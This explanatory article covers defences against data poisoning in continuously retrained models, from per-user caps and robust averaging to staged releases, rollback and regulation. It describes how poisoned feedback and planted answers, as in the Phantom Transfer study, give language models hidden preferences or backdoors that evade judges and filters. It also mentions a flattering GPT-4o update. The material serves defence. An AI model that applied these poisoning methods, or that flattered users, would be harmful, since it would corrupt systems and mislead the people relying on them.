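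An operator needs evidence that the attacker doesn't control to reliably tell real drift from poisoning. Trusted labels are the most direct kind. If staff check 100 random parcel notices, they should find about 30 fraudulent ones if the drift is real and about 2 if it isn't, a gap far too large to be chance. But if the fraudsters copied genuine notices word for word, staff couldn't identify the fakes by reading them and would have to ask the delivery company which notices it sent. For a chatbot, there may be no fact to check. To find out whether users now prefer shorter replies, for example, the operator would need a panel of people it has reason to trust.

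Comparing reports from old and new accounts is an easier way to check whether a change is real or the result of poisoning. If long-standing customers and new accounts each report about 30% of the notices, the change is probably real. If long-standing customers report 2% and accounts opened last week report 80%, it probably isn't, although a real fraud might also target new customers first.

In a factory, the equivalent is to compare a sensor with other instruments. A boiler that is really running hotter will also burn more fuel and raise the pressure, and an attacker who has corrupted only the temperature sensor can't change the fuel and pressure readings. This works as long as the instruments are separate. An intruder in the plant's network may control all of them, and a software update may change all their readings without any attack.

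### Limits per user

An operator can also limit how much any one person contributes, without deciding who is honest. Bursztein recommends capping the number of examples each user can supply, or giving each example less weight as the user supplies more.

Suppose an update uses 100,000 votes, and an attacker cast 10,000 of them, or 10%, from 50 accounts with 200 votes each. A cap of five votes per account cuts the attacker's total to 250. If no honest user cast more than five, all 90,000 honest votes remain and the poisoning ratio drops to 0.28%. To get back to 10%, the attacker would need 2,000 accounts, 40 times as many. With 5,000 accounts, the attacker could supply 25,000 votes, or 22%, without exceeding the cap.

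However, the cap can also remove honest votes, because some honest users vote much more than others. If 15,000 occasional users cast two votes each and 1,000 enthusiasts cast 60 each, the total is again 90,000, but the cap removes 55,000 of those honest votes.

| Attacker | Attacker's votes | Share if the cap removes no honest votes | Share if it removes 55,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 accounts, no cap | 10,000 | 10% | 10% |
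| 50 accounts, cap of five | 250 | 0.28% | 0.71% |
| 5,000 accounts, cap of five | 25,000 | 22% | 42% |

A cap on each user's votes can make poisoning worse if the attacker has enough accounts, because it discards honest votes and keeps the attacker's. Bursztein warns that such limits encourage attackers to create fake accounts, and that the widespread use of these limits has been a major reason for the growth of black markets in accounts and IP addresses. He suggests applying limits to IP addresses as well as users.

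A cap also does little when many users act together. Bursztein describes how users of the forum 4chan tried to lower the ranking of CNN's app in 2017 by leaving thousands of one-star ratings. A cap would not have stopped the 200 accounts in the earlier spam example either, because they outnumbered honest users on one mailshot by clicking just once each. To stop such attacks, the operator has to look at how votes are distributed within each subject, and ask for trusted labels where a few new accounts outnumber everyone else. Bursztein advises never connecting feedback directly to a penalty, but first checking whether it is authentic and combining it with other signals.

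### Weighting people by their record

Caps treat all accounts alike, whereas a reputation system gives more weight to people who have been right before. If user $i$ has agreed with trusted labels a fraction $q_i$ of the time, and users make their mistakes independently, the best weight for that user's vote between two equally likely labels is

$$w_i = \ln\frac{q_i}{1-q_i}$$

Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and someone who guesses gets 0. If three people with a 60% record say "spam" and one with a 90% record says "not spam", "not spam" wins 2.20 to 1.22.

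Fake accounts break the assumption of independence. Two hundred accounts with a 60% record have a combined weight of 81, enough to outvote 36 people with a 90% record, even if one person controls all 200. An attacker can also earn a good record by labelling easy cases correctly and then lie about the one case that matters. A new user starts with no record, so the system gives little weight to some of the people who may be the first to see a new kind of data.

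A Meta study, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), measured how much an operator could gain by identifying trolls. It trained a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using data from "helpers" and "trolls". The error rate was 4% with helpers alone and 31% when half the contributors were trolls who gave wrong labels. Removing all the trolls' data lowered it to 8%, the best that perfect detection could achieve in that setting. The error rate was still 4 points higher than with helpers alone because there was less data.

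Trolls who marked unsafe messages as safe, but labelled safe ones correctly, produced an error rate of 21%. They did less damage than the trolls who lied about everything, but they would be harder to detect from their labelling record because part of it is true. An attacker who wants to change a single answer could be truthful about nearly everything else.

### Outliers, robust averages and small steps

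Other defences change the training procedure instead of judging the users. Training usually averages the gradients from all the examples, so one extreme example can dominate the update. An operator can discard extreme examples, limit the size of each gradient (clipping), or replace the mean with the median. The table compares the three kinds of average when each of 100 users pushes one parameter up or down, with clipping at a size of 1.

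| Users' pushes | Mean | Clipped mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 honest at +1, 5 attackers at −100 | −4.05 | +0.90 | +1 |
| 80 honest at +1, 20 honest at −3 | +0.20 | +0.60 | +1 |
| 40 honest at +1, 60 honest at −3 | −1.40 | −0.20 | −3 |

In the first row, clipping and the median both defeat the attack. In the second, the 20 users at −3 are programmers whose library has just changed, and they have no effect on the median. They shift it only in the third row, when they have become the majority. Outlier removal has the same problem because the first examples of a real change are also outliers.

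These methods also help less when the data are votes, because a user can't send a gradient 100 times the normal size by clicking thumbs-up. The poisoned votes in *LLM Hypnosis* did harm by agreeing with each other, and none was extreme.

Taking smaller steps limits what a single poisoned batch can do. In the simplest case, with one parameter $w$, a batch that pulls it towards the value $y_t$, and a penalty of strength $h$ for moving, the update is

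$$w_t = \arg\min_w\left\{\tfrac12(w-y_t)^2 + \tfrac{h}{2}(w-w_{t-1})^2\right\} = \frac{y_t + h\,w_{t-1}}{1+h}$$

Each update moves the parameter a fraction $1/(1+h)$ of the way to $y_t$. With $h = 1$, one poisoned batch moves the model halfway to the attacker's target. With $h = 9$, it moves the model only 10% of the way, but the model then needs 22 updates instead of four to get 90% of the way to a genuine, permanent change. An attacker who can poison every batch moves the model as fast as genuine drift does.

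Hu and Duan refine this by letting most updates through and cancelling the suspicious ones. An unusually large jump in the parameters can mean that the new data are poisoned, or that they are clean and are correcting a model that earlier poison had displaced. Hu and Duan therefore calculate a score from the last two updates together, designed to remove the influence of everything before them. A high score doesn't show which of the two updates was bad, so if the score is too high, the system discards both and returns to the model from before them.

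They tested this on two image collections, each split into 100 tasks, 10 of which they poisoned. The method detected all the attacks. In one experiment, which trained only the last layer of a large pretrained network, accuracy stayed deceptively stable during the attacks while the score rose sharply. They also tried iCaRL, which replays stored examples. Because those examples were clean, iCaRL coped with the occasional attacks better than elastic weight consolidation did without the new check. However, it did significantly worse than the penalty-based methods when the attacker frequently added noise to the data.

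### What a guarantee covers

A certificate is a proof that no attack of a specified kind can do more than a specified amount of damage, whereas an experiment only shows how a defence performs against the attacks that somebody tried. The earlier limit on how far an attacker can drag a moving average is an example of a certificate. An operator can also use such a limit to choose the detector's settings. With 10% hostile points the limit was $0.11r$, where $r$ is the radius within which the detector accepts points, so if the application can tolerate a shift of at most 0.05, $r$ must be at most 0.45.

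Most certificates assume that the attacker prepares all the poison before training begins. Realistically, an attacker can watch a model learn from live feedback and adjust. *Keeping up with Dynamic Attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) provides a framework for computing certificates against such an attacker, and uses them to design learning algorithms that are harder to poison. It tests the framework only on estimating an average and on classification into two classes, and leaves the extension to human feedback on large models, which motivated the work, for later research.

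Hu and Duan's guarantee is for rare but unlimited attacks. Let $T$ be the number of tasks, $K$ the number that the attacker poisons, $w_T$ the final parameters, $w^*$ the true ones, and $\epsilon$ the permitted probability that the check ever raises a false alarm on clean tasks. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert w_T - w^*\rVert^2 = O\!\left(\frac{K^2}{\epsilon\,T}\right)$$

where $O$ means "at most proportional to". With $\epsilon = 5\%$ and 10 poisoned tasks, the fraction is 20 after 100 tasks and 0.2 after 10,000. Those are not error rates, because the constant of proportionality is missing, but they show that the damage fades if the attacks stop. Because $K$ is squared, ten times as many poisoned tasks require a hundred times as many tasks in total for the same bound.

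The theorem assumes linear regression, an attacker who alters only labels, and a single $w^*$ that never changes. The inputs may vary from task to task, but the correct answer for a given input must stay the same. The guarantee of recovery from poisoning therefore doesn't cover concept drift, where the model has to learn new answers.

### A bound that grows with the square root

*Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) provides a guarantee for language models by severely restricting how data can affect them. Its method, BBoxER, makes a small random change to a model, compares the changed version with the best one so far, and keeps the winner, without calculating gradients. If users choose the winner by majority vote, a million votes provide only one bit of information, which is the version that won.

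To change the final model, an attacker has to reverse at least one of these results, which is possible only when the honest vote is nearly tied. Let $s$ be the number of votes in each comparison, $b$ the number of comparisons and $m$ the number of votes that the attacker can alter in each. The published theorem states that

$$P(\text{final model changes}) \le \frac{b\,(2m+1)}{\sqrt{2\pi s}}$$

This bound is too low by a factor of two because the proof underestimates how often votes tie. When 100 people vote at random, they split 50–50 about 8% of the time, but the formula in the proof allows at most 4%. Doubling the right-hand side fixes the bound.

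If $s$ = 1,000,000 and $b$ = 100, an attacker who alters one vote in each comparison has at most a 24% chance of changing the final model. With five altered votes the bound is 88% (44% in the published version), and with six or more it exceeds 100% and is uninformative. With 100 million votes per comparison, the bound remains informative up to 62 altered votes. The number of hostile votes the operator can tolerate grows with the square root of $s$, so a hundred times as many voters raises it only about tenfold, and it shrinks as a share of all votes. The theorem therefore protects a growing service well against a fixed handful of attackers, but poorly against attackers who make up a fixed percentage of its users.

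In practice the method may be much harder to attack than the bound implies, since the bound assumes that every comparison could be close. If 51% of a million voters prefer one version, an attacker has to change more than 10,000 votes to reverse the result. The attacker also can't write the candidates and can only influence which of two randomly generated versions survives.

This protection slows learning. With 300 comparisons, one version of Llama 3.1 8B improved from 77.3% to 78.6% on school maths problems, and a smaller Qwen model improved from 80.0% to 83.6%. Those experiments compared models on 7,473 problems with known answers rather than on users' votes. At that size, the bound is above 100% even for a single altered result. A service as busy as Cursor's Tab could collect a million votes per comparison, but if each comparison took a full release cycle, which is 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab,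 100 comparisons would take about a week.

The theorem does not cover the methods that such services use. Labiad and colleagues state that their results don't apply to GRPO or REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, because these pass far more than one bit of information at a time from the data to the parameters.

### Phantom Transfer

The defences discussed so far limit the influence of data. Inspecting the data and removing the poison would be simpler, but *Phantom Transfer* (2026) shows that this can fail badly. The attacker supplies short, ordinary-looking answers to everyday requests. None of the answers openly praises the attacker's chosen subject, but a model trained on them develops a preference for it. Draganov, Dur and colleagues measured this preference by asking the model to name its favourite in 50 differently worded questions.

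The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the attacker's subject after training on the poisoned data. Models trained on clean data almost never did. The "judge" is another language model that was told the attack method and the subject, and removed any answer it flagged as suspicious.

| Subject | A random 10% removed | Judge | Every answer reworded by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
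| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences on the data, including the random removal in the first column, which serves as a control. The word-frequency filters and the judges each found less than 6% of the poisoned examples, and wrongly flagged about the same share of clean ones. They can detect more obvious poison, since they caught every example of an older attack that used a conspicuous trigger word. Even a classifier trained on real samples of the poison stopped only one of four attacks on the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. Still, a defence can weaken an attack that survives it. Rewording cut the Reagan result on GPT-4.1 mini from 78% to 24%.

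When the researchers questioned the trained model directly, a judge found something odd in every evaluation of the standard attack, compared with 30% of evaluations of a clean model. This check worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger phrase.

This attacker has far more power than someone who can only vote. The attacker writes the answers, and in the experiments these answers made up 100% of the training data unless stated otherwise. A voter can only make some of the deployed model's own answers more likely, and that model has no hidden preference to pass on. Draganov and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers and did not test reinforcement learning. Their results are therefore not evidence that a ChatGPT user could do the same with a thumbs-up. They apply more directly to an operator who buys answers from a contractor or trains on another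 model's output. Tencent's Echo falls in between, because it trains on code that users have written or kept, but no single user supplies much of it.

The share of poisoned data also mattered more than the number of poisoned examples. In one test, 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. Researchers found the opposite for backdoors in planted documents, where a nearly constant number of documents was enough. If the share matters more in other cases too, an operator who can't recognise this kind of poison could still weaken it by limiting how much of the training set comes from any one supplier.

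## How should an update be tested, released and reversed?

No defence keeps out every poisoned example, and unpoisoned data can also make a model worse, so it is sensible to treat each retrained model as possibly faulty. Releasing it in stages gives the operator several chances to find a fault while few people are using the model.

In the earlier spam filter example, the operator has retrained the filter on a week of user reports, mainly to catch fake parcel notices.

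### From a fixed test to full release

The operator first runs the candidate on a fixed set of emails with trusted labels, which Bursztein calls a "golden dataset". He recommends including known attacks and normal content, and launching a new classifier only if it handles them accurately. The test can catch forgetting, for example if the filter has learned about parcel notices but no longer recognises prize scams. It can also catch poisoning that makes the filter accept a known attack.

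An updated spam filter can score higher overall while missing scams that the old filter caught. Suppose the test set has 2,000 emails, including 40 prize scams that the old filter caught. If the updated filter misses all 40 but corrects 50 other mistakes, its accuracy rises by half a percentage point. The operator therefore needs a separate pass mark for each important kind of email.

A fixed test set also goes out of date. If fraudsters now send word-for-word copies of old parcel notices, the label "good" on those notices is wrong, and a candidate that has learned to flag them will fail the test. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a conceptual paper about running language models, recommends testing each update on both a persistent set and a fresh set of shifted data.

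Repeated use weakens a test too. If a faulty candidate has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the operator tries 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, assuming their results are independent. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), its guidance on medical devices that contain AI, the US Food and Drug Administration asks manufacturers how they will stop developers from learning too much about a test set they reuse.

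The next step is a silent run, which Bursztein calls a dark launch. The old filter and the candidate both classify the same live emails, but only the old filter's verdicts take effect. Abbas and colleagues measure how often two versions differ:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x}\big[\,g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\,\big]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the outcome that version $t$ chooses for request $x$. For the filter, the outcome is "spam" or "good". For a chatbot, it might be answering, refusing or passing the request to a person.

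Suppose the two filters disagree on 600 of 100,000 emails, so $D$ is 0.6%. With only two classes, exactly one filter is right about each of the 600. If people label them and the candidate is right about 420 and the old filter about 180, the candidate's accuracy is $(420-180)/100{,}000$, or 0.24 percentage points, higher. This calculation doesn't require labels for the other 99,400 emails. The candidate's 180 new mistakes are also worth examining. If 150 of them are genuine notices from one delivery company, a rival may have been sending false reports.

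A silent run doesn't expose mistakes that both versions make. For chatbots, Abbas and colleagues point out that $D$ also misses changes in the content of answers. A coding assistant that starts writing insecure programs still counts as answering, so the operator has to score correctness separately. The old version will also sometimes produce different outcomes for the same request because of ordinary randomness. If this happens on 3% of repeated requests, randomness could account for much of a $D$ of 5% between versions.

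Small differences can also add up, as they did with the flattering replies. Twenty updates with a $D$ of 1% each could together change the outcome of 20% of requests. The FDA recommends comparing each modified device with the original as well as with the last modified version.

Bursztein mentions backtesting, or running the candidate on past traffic, as another way to compare versions. It is quicker than waiting for live emails, but past traffic contains no examples of new kinds of fraud.

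Neither method shows how people react to the candidate, because users see only the old version's output. In a silent run of Cursor's Tab, nobody could accept or reject the new suggestions. So the operator next runs an A/B test on a small, random share of users. The test can reveal slow responses, faults that occur only on busy servers, and mail that users keep moving out of the spam folder.

A trial needs about 43,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.2% in the share of users who complain. If 1% of users receive the update, the service must have about 4.3 million users. It also helps to measure something that training didn't reward, because users may like a worse model, as they seemed to when OpenAI tested its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025.

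Finally, the operator widens the release and keeps monitoring it. Rare faults may appear only at this stage. If a fault affects one email in 100,000, it will occur about once every ten days in a trial that handles 10,000 emails a day, but about ten times a day in a full release that handles a million. Monitoring can also catch harm that takes weeks to show, such as a missed invoice, if someone traces the resulting complaint to the right version.

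### When poison affects one prompt in 10,000

Suppose poisoning has changed a chatbot's answer to one prompt in 10,000. The chance that a random test of 1,000 prompts includes even one of them is

$$1 - 0.9999^{1000} = 9.5\%$$

Raising the chance to 95% takes about 30,000 prompts. Even then, the model may give the bad answer only some of the time, and the grader has to recognise it. A single failure among thousands of prompts is also unlikely to stop a release.

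When the poison changes a clear outcome, comparing versions means far fewer examples need labelling to find it. Suppose a poisoned spam filter gives the wrong verdict on one email in 10,000 and disagrees with the old filter on 0.6% of mail. If the old filter was right about the affected emails, they make up one in 60 of the disagreements. Labelling 200 random disagreements then has a 97% chance of finding at least one affected email.

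But a backdoor has no effect until somebody sends its trigger. If no email in the silent run contains the attacker's phrase, the run may show no important difference between the two filters. So an operator also needs targeted tests, written to look for a particular kind of harm.

The operator can start choosing targeted tests by searching the update's training data for subjects on which a few accounts supplied most of the feedback, then writing ordinary questions about those subjects. If poisoned feedback affects the answers to 20% of questions on one such subject, a test of 20 questions has a 99% chance of including an affected one. Some targeted tests belong in every release, regardless of the data. The *LLM Hypnosis* experiments suggest that a coding assistant trained on votes should always be tested for insecure code. Targeted tests still depend on guessing what the attacker wanted, and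 no list of questions can cover every trigger phrase.

### Going back to an earlier version

When a released update proves faulty, the quickest repair is usually a rollback, which restores an earlier version. For this, the operator needs a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's parameters, and should also keep the matching system prompt, classifiers and serving code. To prepare for surprises, Bursztein advises having controls that delay or halt processing while engineers investigate, and deciding in advance whom to call.

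The latest checkpoint may already be bad. If a service releases a version every five hours, as Cursor can, and discovers a poisoned answer after three days, it has made about 14 releases in that time, each building on the one before. If the fault has persisted since it first appeared, the operator can find the first bad version in at most four tests by testing the middle version, discarding the half that can't contain the first bad one, and repeating.

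The operator then has to find out which data went into that version and who supplied them. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other US, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, recommends keeping a cryptographically signed record of where data came from and how they changed. New entries go at the end of the record, and nobody can edit the old ones unnoticed. The document also recommends signing the data used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and aborting a training run if the database fails its certificate check.

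A valid signature shows who signed a record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are true. A false vote from a real account would pass the check. If the operator later discovers the false vote, the signature helps them find everything else that account contributed.

Rollback fails if the poisoned data stay in the training store. In the earlier spam example, 200 accounts supplied 87% of the labels on one mailshot. If the operator restores last week's filter but keeps those labels, the next retraining will probably repeat the mistake. The operator also has to deal with anything derived from them, such as labels that the bad model assigned to new cases, or a reward model trained on the false votes. If the accounts are still active, they can supply more false labels.

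Removing data conflicts with keeping a permanent record. NSA and its partners recommend an append-only database where feasible, but concede that operators may need to delete old data. For poisoned data, a reasonable compromise is to keep the entries as evidence but exclude them from training.

A rollback also discards good changes. The restored filter will miss the fake parcel notices again until the operator retrains it on clean reports. To reduce the need for rollbacks when adding new facts, Abbas and colleagues suggest first putting the information in a store outside the model, where mistakes are easy to correct. The operator then watches how the system uses it and trains the model only on what proves stable. This method suits a fact such as a changed returns policy better than a skill such as recognising a new style of fraud.

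### What customers of a hosted model can do

Customers can't inspect a provider's training data or restore its checkpoints, but they can often control when they move to a new version. The simplest precaution is to pin the version by requesting a dated snapshot instead of an alias. The customer's program then stays on that snapshot until the customer changes it or the provider retires it. Pinning doesn't freeze the rest of the system, so it might not have protected customers from serving faults like those that degraded Claude in 2025. Customers also can't confirm from outside that the snapshot is unchanged. The Silent Updates Scorecard found this gap at all nine companies it assessed.

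Chishti and colleagues proposed a fuller procedure in April 2026. The customer writes a production contract, which lists what the model must do for the customer's application to work. The customer then runs a regression suite on each version, a set of tests that checks these requirements, grouped by kind of risk. A compatibility gate compares each group's results with the contract and triggers a review if any group falls short.

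An example contract for a coding assistant requires a pass rate above 95% on database code, correct formatting in every structured output, and no security violations. The customer records the model's name and the time of each test. If the new version fails, the customer can adjust the prompts, change the workflow or switch to a fallback, and test again.

Their small trial of 25 prompts on seven Claude models shows why separate groups are useful. Database and authentication functions were mostly stable across versions, but tasks with structured output varied more. One version wrapped its output in extra metadata, and another wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python. Either change could break a customer's program even if the model had improved on average.

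The researchers chose their thresholds by intuition and left open how many runs a reliable gate needs, but it needs many more than the three to five they used. A model that succeeds only 55% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing five runs out of five. To rule out a success rate of 95% or lower with 95% confidence, the customer needs 59 passes in a row. Similarly, 100 tests without a security violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to about 3%.

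A compatibility gate can block an update only while the old version remains available. If the provider changes a model without notice, or the customer uses an alias that switches to the new version automatically, the new version is already handling requests when the customer tests it. The tests can then only detect problems after release, and their value depends on how often the customer runs them and whether a fallback is ready.

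### What regulators require and advise

Medical regulators have had to decide whether a manufacturer may keep updating a device after they approve it. The European Union's AI Act raises the same question for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and education. The table compares these two regimes with the security agencies' guidance.

| | FDA change plans | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | NSA and partners |
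|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | A plan is optional, but departing from an authorised one can be unlawful | Binding | Advice |
| Continuous updating | Possible within limits that FDA has authorised | Allowed, with safeguards against feedback loops | Recommends regular updates and fresh verification |
| Poisoning | Asks what controls prevent malicious changes to the data | Requires countermeasures where appropriate | Recommends records of origin, signatures and data screening |

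In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs FDA's permission for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law exempts changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which FDA reviews and authorises together with the device. Under FDA's current guidance, issued in August 2025, the plan describes the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks.

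The guidance is not binding, and in the 2024 text "should" means a recommendation. But according to that text, departing from an authorised plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or a court order. The guidance advises manufacturers to commit in the plan to recording any test failure they can't resolve and withholding the change. Its appendix includes a question about whether there will be criteria for a rollback, but doesn't prescribe any.

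FDA gives the hypothetical example of software that raises an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The manufacturer's update plan allows retraining the software to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. The manufacturer can release a version that meets those terms without a new submission. In a second scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't add that claim under the plan, because the plan has no method for testing it.

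The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, which it calls "continuous learning", but notes that they add complexity. It suggests setting boundaries on what an automatic update may change, and recommends that any plan contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. These recommendations fit yearly or monthly retraining better than an open-ended loop in which users' reactions determine what the model learns.

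Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. They must also take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial, so developers benefit from defining future updates in advance, as they do with FDA. These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

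The security agencies' guidance covers a much wider range of systems but is voluntary. NSA's announcement says organisations are "encouraged to adopt" the practices. The guidance treats drift as normal and recommends regular updates to counter it. It also calls for verification and validation each time new data or user feedback enters the model, and for cleaning the data before every process that adjusts the parameters.

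Read literally, that advice would apply to every five-hour update of Composer. The advice sets no minimum number of tests or maximum failure rate, so a brief automated check might satisfy it. FDA's change plans and the AI Act's high-risk duties would not normally govern those updates, because Composer is a general coding assistant, not a medical device or one of the Act's listed high-risk uses.
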